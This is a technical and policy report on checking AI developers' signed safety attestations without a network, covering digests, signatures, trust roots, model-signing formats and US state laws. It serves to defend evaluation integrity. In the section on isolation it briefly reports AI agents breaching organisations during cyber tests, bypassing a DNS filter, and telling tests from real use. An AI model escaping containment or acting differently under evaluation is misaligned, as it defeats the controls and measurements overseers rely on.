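# Verifying AI Developers' Safety Attestations Without a Network Connection

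## Safety attestations and why they are checked without a network

A safety attestation is a signed statement, by an AI model's developer or someone who has tested it, that the model has a particular safety property or passed a particular test. An evaluation record should support the attestation with files that document the test, including the model version, prompts, settings, outputs and grades. A regulator or auditor who wants to rely on the attestation has to check it, sometimes on a computer with no network connection. There, they can't look up whether a signing key is still valid, whether the developer has withdrawn the claim, or even what day it is.

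Four parties take part. The developer trains the model and usually makes the claim. An evaluator runs the tests, and may work for the developer or for an outside organisation. A regulator is the public body that receives the claim. The verifier is whoever checks the evidence, together with the machine they use. The regulator's staff often do the checking, but sometimes an auditor whom the developer pays does it, which affects how much the verdict can be trusted.

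### The claims developers make

The most familiar claims appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that these reports often mention evaluation results but can include little detail about how they were reached. Evaluators publish statements too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but that it received four. SecureBio made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days.

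Developers submit other claims directly to a government office. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. By default, these summaries are due every three months.

Outsiders have long had trouble checking statements like these. In an early summary of the problem, OpenAI said that people outside an organisation can find it hard to verify whether its AI systems match its stated principles. It listed ten possible remedies, including third-party auditing, audit trails and secure hardware.

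When someone reads a system card on a developer's website, their browser checks that it has reached the developer's server, which gives a modest guarantee of the card's origin. That guarantee is lost when the file is copied to a drive. The company's logo on the copy doesn't prove its origin, because anyone can make a document with that logo. A digital signature provides proof of origin that can travel with the file.

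### Digests, signatures and certificates

A digest is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file flips roughly half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given one, and blind guessing would take something like 2^256 attempts. So a verifier who knows the right digest can check a copy of the file, wherever it has been, by recomputing the digest and comparing the two. A digest alone doesn't prove where a file came from, because a forger who swaps the file can also swap the digest stored beside it.

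A signature ties the digest to whoever holds a particular key. The signer generates two matched keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to turn a digest into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check whether a signature matches a digest.

One common method, RSA, is simple enough to follow with toy numbers. Take the primes 61 and 53, whose product is 3233. The signer publishes 3233 and 17 as the public key and keeps 2753 secret. The secret number has a special property: if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3233, raising a number to the power 2753 and then to the power 17 brings back the original number. Suppose the file's digest is 2790. Then:

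- The signer computes 2790^2753 mod 3233, which is 65. That is the signature.
- The verifier computes 65^17 mod 3233, which is 2790.
- The verifier recomputes the digest from the file and sees whether it is 2790 too.

If someone has altered the file, its digest comes out as some other number and the check fails. To sign the altered file the forger needs 2753, and the known way to get it is to split 3233 back into its primes. A child could do that here. Real signers use products of more than 600 digits, which nobody can split with any known method on today's computers. (Real schemes also pad the digest before the exponentiation.)

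Checking an attestation requires only the file, the signature and the public key, so it can be done without a network and gives the same result anywhere.

The arithmetic can't establish whose key made the signature. Anybody can generate a pair of keys in a second and label the public one with the name of a famous company. The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party for a stated period. But the certificate is signed with another key, and the verifier has to establish whose key that is too. This process ends at a trust root, a public key or certificate that the verifier accepted in advance and uses to judge all the other signatures. In a typical chain, the holder of the root key signs a certificate for an issuing authority, the authority signs one for the developer, and the developer signs the claim. A trust root that arrives on the same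 drive as the claim is useless, since whoever forged the claim could have made a matching root.

Certificates are also harder to check without a network. Each one is valid only for a stated period, so the verifier needs to know the date. If a key is stolen, the issuer announces a revocation, a notice to stop trusting a key or certificate before it expires. A connected computer can look up the date and any revocations automatically.

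### What the laws and pledges ask for

The three American state laws on advanced AI require developers to make statements, but none of their provisions on reports, filings and audits prescribes a cryptographic signature or a procedure for checking a claim offline. The laws leave others to work out how someone could confirm, later and elsewhere, that a developer made a particular statement.

Section 22757.12 of California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current capability. (The New York and Illinois laws set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.) A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and it may put all of this in a system card. It may not make materially false or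 misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists that exemption and simpler disclosure requirements among the changes to the bill.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much the same reporting duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The required contents are administrative (names, addresses, owners, contacts), but developers must file them "in the form and the manner prescribed by the office". The department may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, according to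 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. So New York could probably ask for signed files without new legislation. Legislators considered compulsory outside auditors but dropped them from the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) addresses verification more directly than the California and New York laws do. It requires large developers to put their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", a requirement that the law firm Wilson Sonsini finds in neither of the other two laws. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts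 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has such a rule. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which falls well short of finding that a particular test result is right.

The audit report must include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. The act does not require a cryptographic signature. A scanned ink signature would seem to be enough, but anyone who has the scan can paste it onto another report.

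Even if the auditor does sign the full report cryptographically, the signature will fail on the regulator's copy. The developer publishes a redacted copy and sends that to the state, and redaction changes the file and therefore the digest. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, observes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The auditor would have to sign the redacted version separately, or sign the report in pieces.

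The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk-management initiatives as voluntary. It counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models during 2025. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards, and any common format for signed claims would presumably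 come out of those meetings.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it leads them to produce model documentation and safety reports. According to NPR, the act itself recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. A verifier working under the code should read its documentation terms directly rather than carry over conclusions from the American statutes.

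For now, a regulator in one of the three states who wants signed claims will have to ask for them, by rule or by agreement with the developer.

### Three places with no network

The Illinois act accounts for one feature of offline work. To protect trade secrets and security, a developer may require the auditor to review materials on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of documents. A verifier can also be without a network in at least two other kinds of place, with different difficulties in each.

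In an auditor's sealed laboratory, someone carries in an evidence package: the attestation, evaluation records, documentation, and any accompanying certificates and proofs. The verifier owns the machine, and installed its software and loaded its trust roots before the package arrived. This arrangement suits the verifier best and the developer least, because the developer has to let the model's weights (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up a trained model) leave its building.

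When inspectors travel to a developer's secure site to examine weights that are kept there, the computer, its clock and most of its software belong to the developer. The inspectors can bring their own trust roots, on paper if necessary. But if they are not allowed to take notes, they cannot record a weight file's 64-character digest, and so cannot show afterwards that the files they examined are the ones the developer later deployed. A digest reveals nothing usable about the weights, so an exception for digests seems worth negotiating before the visit.

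Unlike a lone machine, a classified government network may join hundreds of computers, with their own clock and certificate authority but no link to the internet. Files come in through a controlled transfer after a review, so revocation lists can reach the verifier, but late and on the transfer office's schedule. Getting information out is harder. If the test is secret, the verifier may be unable to ask the developer about a discrepancy without disclosing what the test was.

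### Why anyone accepts the inconvenience

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. All three state laws require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. A verifier's laptop connected to the office wireless network would be an obvious weakness in that security.

Test prompts also need protection. A list of requests that test whether a model will help with weapons is sensitive in itself. Once the list leaks, developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a high refusal rate then mainly shows that the model has seen the questions before.

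A verifier who runs the model's weights, instead of only reading files about them, also has to contain a capable system. Events in the summer of 2026 made this concern less hypothetical. Mascellino recounts incidents during tests at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that those breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

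The laboratories first responded by stopping some of their work. Anthropic (August 2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Both companies also said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Neither the pauses nor the partnerships establish a shared rule for isolating a test machine, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern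 how they work with the companies they assess.

In these episodes, "isolated" described a range of setups, including ones with a filtered connection or a misconfigured setting. A verifier who uses a computer with no network card and no cable has much less to get wrong.

Isolation protects everyone outside the room, but it may also make the model's behaviour during a test a poorer guide to its behaviour with customers. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and the lack of any network connection is a fairly strong hint that the model is being tested.

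### Five questions and an invented case

Wherever the verifier sits, a claim raises five questions:

1. Who said it?
2. Is it unaltered?
3. Which model is it about?
4. Does it still stand?
5. Is it true?

Signatures answer only the first two directly.

Suppose a regulator receives a drive holding 800 GB of model weights in 160 files, 12,000 test transcripts, the model documentation, and a signed claim that the model refuses at least 98% of hazardous requests. The regulator's sealed laboratory has a machine that reads 500 MB a second. It can read the weights in just under 27 minutes and compute a digest for each file, and the 160 digests fit on about four sheets of paper. If each transcript records one hazardous request, the claim implies at least 11,760 refusals and at most 240 failures.

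If the signature verifies through a chain of certificates that ends at a trust root the regulator already held, the regulator has good reason to think that someone with the developer's private key signed this exact claim and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against a courier who changes 91% to 98% and a stranger who invents the whole claim.

A valid signature doesn't establish that the 160 files on the drive are the model described in the claim. If the signed text gives only a product name, the developer may have tested one version and put another on the drive, and the signature will still verify. If the text includes the files' digests, the regulator can confirm that the claim refers to the files on the drive, but not that customers are using the same model.

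The regulator also cannot tell from the drive whether the claim still stands, because the drive holds the same bytes even if the developer has since withdrawn the claim or someone has stolen the key. A developer might announce a withdrawal after finding a fault in the grading, meaning that it no longer makes the claim, although the key that signed it is still sound.

The claim may also be false. Signing takes a fraction of a second whether the figure came from a careful test, a rushed one, or no test at all. Suppose the evaluator ran 15,000 hazardous requests and the model failed to refuse 1,200 of them, a refusal rate of 92%. If someone then leaves out 3,000 transcripts, including 960 of the failures, the remaining 12,000 contain only 240 failures, and the apparent refusal rate rises to exactly 98%. Every transcript on the drive is still genuine, and the signature is valid.

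## Checking the signature and what it covers

An offline verifier has only the evidence package and whatever they installed beforehand. They can't fetch a missing certificate, so they start by listing what is on the drive.

| Item in the evidence package | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Safety attestation and its signature | The verifier has files, but no claim that anyone has committed to |
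| Certificates leading to a trust root | The signature may match a key, but the verifier can't tell whose key it is |
| Model weights | The verifier can't confirm that the claim is about this model |
| Evaluation record | The 98% is a bare number with no transcripts behind it |
| Test code, including the grading program | Nobody can regrade the transcripts or repeat the test |
| System prompt and safeguard configuration | A repeat of the test may measure a different system |
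| Model documentation | Terms in the claim, such as "hazardous request", have no fixed meaning |
| Revocation list, with its date | A signature from a stolen key looks the same as a sound one |
| Trusted timestamp or log receipt | The signing date rests on the developer's word |

The system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. The safeguard configuration contains the settings for the filters that screen requests and replies. A trusted timestamp is an independent service's signed statement that a digest existed at a stated time. A receipt is proof that a public log contains the attestation.

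Like the trust root, the software that checks signatures should already be on the verifier's machine, because a program supplied by a forger could accept any file as valid. If the weights have to stay on the developer's site, the package can contain their digests instead, and the inspectors recompute those digests during the visit.

### From file digests to a signed bundle

The developer in the invented case has 160 weight files to sign. It could sign each one separately, but users could then mix signed files from different versions. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out this problem. Weights from version 2 and a settings file from version 1 would both pass the signature check, although nobody had tested them together. The developer could instead pack everything into one archive and sign that, but then correcting one word in a settings file would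 mean processing all 800 GB again.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses a signed list instead. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and Red Hat describe how a signing program builds one:

1. **Digests.** The program computes a digest for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model).
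2. **Manifest.** It lists each file's path beside its digest. The list takes the form of an in-toto statement, an existing format for claims about software. The files are the statement's "subject", and a separate part called the "predicate" has room for other facts about them.
3. **Envelope.** The signer signs the whole statement once. The program stores the statement and the signature together in a wrapper called a Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
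4. **Bundle.** The program adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. It saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

The manifest for 160 weight files totaling 800 GB might be 20 kilobytes. Because it contains the files' digests, one signature over the manifest protects every file.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends OMS over several older formats, which it describes as slow with large models, hard to implement or built for other purposes. The coalition is an industry group, and its recommendation isn't independent because Mihai Maruseac of Google edited the paper and co-wrote the introduction to OMS.

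### The verifier's steps

The order matters, because a verifier shouldn't rely on anything in a statement before establishing who signed it.

1. Before opening the package, write down whose signature would count for this claim.
2. Follow the certificates in the bundle to a trust root already on the machine, and check that the signer's name is the expected one.
3. Check the signature over the statement. Stop if it fails.
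4. Compare the file names in the manifest with the files on the drive. Reject the package if a listed file is missing or if the drive holds a file that the manifest doesn't list.
5. Recompute the digest of every file and compare it with the manifest.
6. Read the remaining claims and apply any further rules, such as a ban on certain file types.

People are most likely to skip the check for unlisted files, since every listed file can pass even when an extra one has been added. Software that loads a model may read any file in the folder, including the extra one. Some models come in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens it, so an added pickle file could change the model's behaviour or give an attacker control of the machine.

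IBM's *Signature verification* asks users to make sure, before checking a model, that they haven't added, removed or modified any files. The standard OMS tool has an option called "ignore_unsigned_files" that lets unlisted files through, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. This may be useful on a researcher's laptop, but a verifier should leave it off. IBM's own command skips two items left over from Git, the download software. A verifier who allows exceptions like these should name each one in advance and delete the skipped files before loading the model.

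Red Hat signed a small IBM model, deleted one settings file and ran the check again. The tool reported "Signature mismatch", but the signature was stored elsewhere and was still sound. The check failed because the folder no longer matched the manifest. A verifier's log should record the result of each step separately, since a bad signature suggests forgery, while a missing file may only mean a bad copy.

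### How long the digests take

Reading the weights takes most of the time. A portable drive that reads 200 MB a second takes about 67 minutes to read 800 GB, while a solid-state drive that reads 2 GB a second takes under 7 minutes.

With a fast drive, the processor can become the bottleneck. A single core that computes digests at 500 MB a second would need 1,600 seconds for the whole model. Because OMS gives every file its own digest, the verifier can divide the files among several cores. Four such cores, each with 40 files of 5 GB, would finish in 400 seconds. For extremely large models, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing digests for portions of each file.

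Checking only a sample of the files can miss an alteration. If someone has altered one file out of 160, a random sample of 16 has only a 10% chance of including it.

The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends checking a model twice, when it arrives and again just before loading it. So a regulator who copies the weights from the drive to a server should compute the digests of the server's copy too, since checking the drive doesn't verify the files that will run.

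### Bare keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS leaves the choice of signing method to the signer, and the choice affects what an offline verifier needs to have in advance.

With a bare key, the bundle contains no name and no expiry date. The verifier must already have the public key and know which developer it belongs to. That is manageable for a regulator who deals with five developers and can collect each key in person. If a thief copies the private key, though, the format has no way to alert verifiers, and the developer has to deliver a new public key to each of them. A self-signed certificate adds a name, but only the developer vouches for it.

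An organisational certificate comes from an authority inside the developer's company or from an outside firm. The verifier holds the authority's root certificate and can accept new signing keys under it without another visit, but has to know the date and have a recent revocation list.

Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services, avoids long-lived keys. Google (2025) argues that the average developer wouldn't want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. A Sigstore user logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and records the signing in a transparency log, an append-only public list whose operator can't change or hide entries without being detected.

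The signing certificate expires within minutes, but someone who opens the drive a month later can still check the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this works because the certificate and a proof of the log entry travel with the model. The verifier must load the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log beforehand.

Sigstore shifts the risk from a stolen key to a stolen account. IBM signs its Granite models under the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, so anyone who took over that account could sign as IBM. Sigstore's log would record the extra signature, but someone would have to be monitoring the log to notice it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor the log for their own names, which an offline verifier can't do for them.

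Organisational certificates seem better suited to regular filings to a regulator. They name a company instead of an online account, and they don't put a confidential filing's digest in a public log. A developer can run a private Sigstore service to keep its entries out of public view, but then outsiders can't watch the log for misuse.

### Tying the claim to the model

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a file's integrity ("this model has this digest"), its provenance ("this process produced it") and its properties ("it got this score on this test"). The developer needs to connect the OMS signature, which is an integrity claim, to the safety attestation, which is a property claim. Otherwise, the regulator can't tell whether the signed score belongs to the signed model.

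The predicate in an OMS statement could hold the safety claim, but Sigstore describes storing model-card information there as a future aim. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by project contributor ralphbean, proposes separate statements that all identify the same model by a single root digest. This design seems better for safety claims because an outside evaluator can sign a test result without re-signing the developer's files.

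A root digest is a digest computed from other digests. Each of the 160 weight files has a 32-byte digest. A program can join these in a fixed order, which makes 5,120 bytes, and compute the root digest from the result. If one bit changes in any weight file, the root digest changes too. Two programs that join the digests in different orders will get different root digests, so the statement or its specification has to define the method.

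SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, recommends in-toto statements and leaves the choice of predicate to the signer. A shortened statement for the invented case, with an invented predicate, could look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "example-model-weights",
    "digest": {"sha256": "7c1e...a904"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "example-safety-test/v1",
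  "predicate": {
    "claim": "refuses at least 98% of hazardous requests",
    "requests": 12000,
    "refusals": 11760,
    "testFinished": "2026-08-21",
    "evaluationRecord": "sha256:19bd...5e20",
    "testCode": "sha256:e603...77fc",
    "systemPrompt": "sha256:42a8...0d1b",
    "safeguardConfig": "sha256:b5f7...c936",
    "documentation": "sha256:0f6d...81ce"
  }
}
```

The date is only the signer's word. The digests are more useful, because each one prevents a particular substitution after signing.

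The first digest ties the claim to the 160 weight files. Without the digest of the evaluation record, someone could replace embarrassing transcripts with better ones. The developer can still choose which transcripts to include before signing, but can't change them afterward without detection.

The statement includes the test code's digest because the test code contains the grading program. Suppose the grader counts 11,760 refusals in 12,000 requests, or 98%, but 600 of those are empty replies caused by a technical fault. A stricter grader that excluded them would count 11,160 refusals, or 93%. Without the digest, the developer could submit the stricter grader with the 98% score, and nobody would find out that a different grader had produced it unless they ran the grading again.

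A system prompt that tells the model to refuse every chemistry question or a strict filter in front of the model will raise the refusal rate. A rate measured with either in place is weak evidence about a product that runs without it. If the statement includes both digests, the verifier can reconstruct the system that the evaluator tested.

Developers who want to keep some of these files confidential can publish a statement with the digests and show the files only to the verifier. However, someone could guess the contents of a short file and use the digest to confirm the guess. A configuration with ten on/off switches has only 1,024 possible versions, and anyone with the digest could try them all in well under a second. Adding a long random value to the file before computing the digest prevents this.

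### Common failures

A developer might sign the weights with OMS and send the documentation as a PDF in another folder. The OMS tool checks only the model's folder, so it would still report success if someone changed the PDF's definition of "hazardous request" from all weapons-related questions to a short list of banned phrases. The verifier should list the files that the claim depends on, check which ones a signature covers, and treat the rest as unsigned.

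Even a harmless edit to a signed document makes the signature check fail. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the digest, and so can exporting the same PDF again, because the file may contain its creation time. On a classified network, the transfer office may convert incoming documents to remove hidden code, which also changes the digest. The verifier can't tell from a mismatched digest whether the change affected the document's meaning, so they need either the original file or a new signature on the changed one. They shouldn't accept the document just because it looks right.

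Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, causes a more substantial mismatch. If the invented model uses 16 bits for each weight, reducing that to 4 would shrink its weight files from 800 GB to 200 GB. All of these files would have new digests, so the safety attestation would no longer match.

The verifier should accept that failure as correct, because nobody tested the smaller model. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for a new signature on every quantised copy, but a signature over the files establishes only who made the copy. Quantisation can change a model's answers, so an evaluator has to repeat the test before anyone can claim 98% for the 200 GB version.

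### Who signs what today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its online model library, the NGC Catalog, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of them is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on it shows that NVIDIA published those files. Checking whether they match Meta's originals would require a signature or a digest from Meta.

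IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but it calls the feature experimental and warns that later versions may break compatibility.

Both programmes cover model files. Their documentation doesn't establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer signs its evaluation results or system cards, so a regulator should ask each developer. The regulator should also ask which files the signature covers, because a developer could truthfully say that it signs its models while leaving every safety claim unsigned.

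### Proposals from 2026

The four Internet-Drafts described here propose formats that would sign more than model files. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and a draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. All four are individual proposals, and none is a standard.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) contains the broadest proposal. Developers would sign their training data, weights, quantised copies, deployments and every output. Each signed record would contain the digest of the one before. For the training data, a program would build a Merkle tree by combining the documents' digests in pairs until one remained. In the draft's example of 15 million documents, a developer could use about 24 digests to prove that the collection included a particular document,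 without revealing the other documents.

Sharif's approach to quantised copies would help with the mismatch described above. The developer would sign a record that links the copy to the original and lists the error introduced in each layer. An unusually large error might point to tampering. Sharif cites research in which attackers had an 88.7% success rate planting harmful changes in quantised models that still passed standard security checks. The record wouldn't establish how often the copy refuses hazardous requests.

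Sharif's checking procedure also relies on a network connection. The verifier fetches the developer's current keys from its website and learns that a key has been stolen when it disappears from the list. The recommended limit on an output's age is 300 seconds, which is too short for delivery by courier, so an offline verifier would have to set a different limit. The draft carried an expiry date of October 2, 2026.

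*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) uses "receipt" to mean a signed record of a single answer, not proof of an entry in a log. Software inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area that protects running code from the machine's operator, would sign the digests of the model, the request and the response. In the invented case, the regulator would get one record for each of the 12,000 transcripts and could detect a later change to any transcript.

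These records would also carry sequence numbers, so gaps might reveal that an evaluator had left out 3,000 transcripts. But Tsyrulnikov warns that the numbers restart whenever the software does and that compromised software could write any number. According to the draft, the request and response digests also don't prove that the model produced that response to that request.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) builds on an existing standard for reports about devices. An AI agent (software that acts with little human supervision) would present digests of its model and its input policy, an identifier for its training data, and a list of the services it may call. A verifier could use the input-policy digest to check part of the safeguard configuration. The draft's expiry date was August 27, 2026.

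Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, propose signed claims about how far outsiders can inspect a system. Their September 16 version has five levels:

1. A public log contains the software's digest.
2. Outsiders can also run the software in a test environment.
3. The source code is public.
4. Outsiders can rebuild the same software from that code.
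5. A computer has checked a mathematical proof about the software or its protocols.

The system's overall level is the lowest level of any of its claims, so a system with one claim at level 4 and another at level 2 gets level 2. The evidence consists of links, typically to websites, so an offline verifier could use it only if someone had copied the linked files into the package. A high level also isn't evidence of safe behaviour, because a company could publish all its code and prove its encryption correct while the model answered every hazardous request.

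| Proposal | Weights | Training data | Individual outputs | Rules on inputs | Safety test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tsyrulnikov | Yes | No | Yes | Version label only | No |
| Messous | Yes | Identifier only | No | Yes | No |
| Laurie and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |

A regulator that wants a signed refusal rate tied to a model and a test, as in the sample statement, would therefore have to define the fields itself and require developers to fill them in.

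## Choosing trust roots and assessing how keys are held

Even a complete signed statement depends on a trust root, which the verifier has to choose before the evidence arrives. A root supplied on the same drive as the evidence proves nothing, because a forger who supplies it can also make a complete certificate chain, with the right signer's name and matching digests, in a few seconds.

Adding more signatures to the drive doesn't help, because the forger can add those too. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, doesn't address this problem. It assumes the user received a good copy of the first root file by some other route, so the verifier has to arrange that route.

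### Getting a root before the evidence arrives

A root file is small, and a careful import might take two people an hour:

1. Get the root file from a source that the package's sender doesn't control, such as an official gazette or a meeting in person.
2. Get the file's digest through a second channel, such as a call to a phone number already on record. An email from the person who sent the package doesn't count.
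3. Carry the file to the offline machine on a fresh disc, separately from any evidence, and compute its digest there.
4. Have one person read the expected digest aloud from paper while another follows the computed one on the screen.
5. Write down the digest, the source, the date, both people's names and the kinds of claim the root may vouch for.
6. Install the root from an account that the staff who open evidence packages can't use.

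The two people should compare all 64 characters. If they check only the first four and last four, a forger can keep changing an unused field in a fake root file until those eight characters match. That takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or around 7 minutes on a computer that makes 10 million a second.

The date matters because root files become outdated. GitHub hosts software projects and issues signed records of how they were built. In its instructions for checking those records offline, it recommends generating a new root file whenever new signed material comes in. The file has no built-in expiry date and keeps working for anything signed before it was generated. It also works for later signatures, but only until the Sigstore service behind them replaces its keys, typically a few times a year.

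Suppose the regulator imported such a file on July 1, Sigstore replaced its keys on August 1, and the developer signed its claim on August 21. The check would fail even though nothing is wrong with the signature. The verifier's log should record that the machine has no root for this signature, and the regulator's own staff should fetch a newer file before anyone suspects forgery. They should do this even if it would be convenient for the developer to include the update on the drive.

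### Four places a root could come from

A regulator could accept roots from several sources, and each requires trust in different people.

| Source of the root | Whom the verifier has to trust | How an offline verifier gets a new root |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own key | The developer's staff and their key storage | By hand from the developer, or in a file signed with the old key |
| An authority run by the regulator | The office that issues the certificates | Staff carry a new root file to each machine |
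| Sigstore's public service | Its keyholders and operators, and the company that runs the signer's login | Staff download a new root file and carry it across |
| A qualified electronic seal | The European Commission, a national authority and an approved certificate provider | An official notice, followed by signed lists |

The developer's own key requires no third party, and nobody outside the company can sign with it unless they steal it. But nobody else confirms that the key belongs to the developer. A developer could give one key to a regulator in California and a different one to a regulator in New York, and later deny that the second was its own. A paper handover record with the key's digest, the date and an officer's signature would make that denial harder. Key replacement is a bigger weakness, because if the old key alone can approve the new one, a thief who copies the old key can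 choose its replacement.

A regulator that runs its own certificate authority can load a single root on every offline machine and issue certificates to developers and outside evaluators on the same terms. However, staff who control the authority could issue a certificate in a developer's name and sign a false claim with it, which would matter most in a dispute over what the developer had claimed. To limit this risk, developers should generate their own private keys and submit only the public keys. The regulator should also send each developer a list of every certificate issued in that developer's name.

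Running an authority includes distributing its root file. Petrov (2026), who describes setting up a private Sigstore service, notes that every environment that checks signatures needs this file and that distributing it by hand is inconvenient. A regulator-run list has some precedent. Aloaha's *EU List of Trusted Lists*, a software vendor's page, mentions a European Commission register of age-verification providers in the same format as the EU's lists for electronic signatures.

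A developer using Sigstore's public service has no long-lived key to guard, and Sigstore expects its log to help expose a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* describes how the project chose five keyholders from different companies and regions and planned for them to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. The keyholders are responsible for all policy changes, according to Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust*, so a verifier who accepts this root also accepts their future decisions. Neither the keyholders nor the company that runs the signer's login has a particular duty to a regulator. A verifier may also need a second root, because GitHub uses the public service for public projects and its own Sigstore service for private ones.

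#### Qualified seals under EU law

An electronic seal is a company's counterpart to a person's electronic signature. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a qualified seal requires a certificate from an approved provider and a certified signing device. Under the current rule, set out in Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals*, the law presumes that data under a qualified seal are intact and that their stated origin is correct. The UK's version, *Chapter III Trust Services*, contains the same presumption.

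A developer that wanted to disown a sealed claim would therefore start at a disadvantage in a European court. The presumption doesn't cover whether the model refuses 98% of hazardous requests. An American regulator could still check the seal's cryptography, but the EU presumption wouldn't apply in an American court.

The chain starts in the EU's Official Journal, where the Commission publishes the certificates that may sign its master list. The master list points to each member state's list of approved providers. This suits an offline verifier because no AI developer controls the Official Journal.

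Between notices in the Official Journal, the European Commission can change the certificates by archiving a signed "pivot" list that contains the new set. According to the Commission's *LOTL Pivot Mechanism Explanation*, verifiers should start from the certificates in the Official Journal and check each pivot list against the certificates announced in the previous list. Verifiers have 15 days to take a change into account. Occasionally the Commission publishes a new notice and drops the old pivot lists.

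It scheduled one of these resets for April 2026. SiVa's *LOTL update April 2026*, a notice for users of a program that checks European signatures, warned that anyone who hadn't installed the new certificates before April 29 could not load the European lists. A sealed laboratory that imports updates once a quarter could easily miss a 15-day window. The laboratory would have to import the new notice before it could use the current lists.

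A master list needs only one signature from any authorised certificate, so a thief with a single list-signing key could make a convincing pivot list. To fool connected users, the thief would also have to put the list on the Commission's website. A list that arrives by courier doesn't have that protection, which is another reason for the verifier's staff to download it themselves.

For regular filings from a handful of developers, a certificate authority run by the regulator seems the best choice, provided the developers keep their own private keys. A European regulator could also accept qualified seals, so that it has fewer identity checks to do itself. Sigstore suits models that anyone can download better. The developer's own key is a reasonable stopgap while a regulator sets up something better.

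### How The Update Framework replaces root keys

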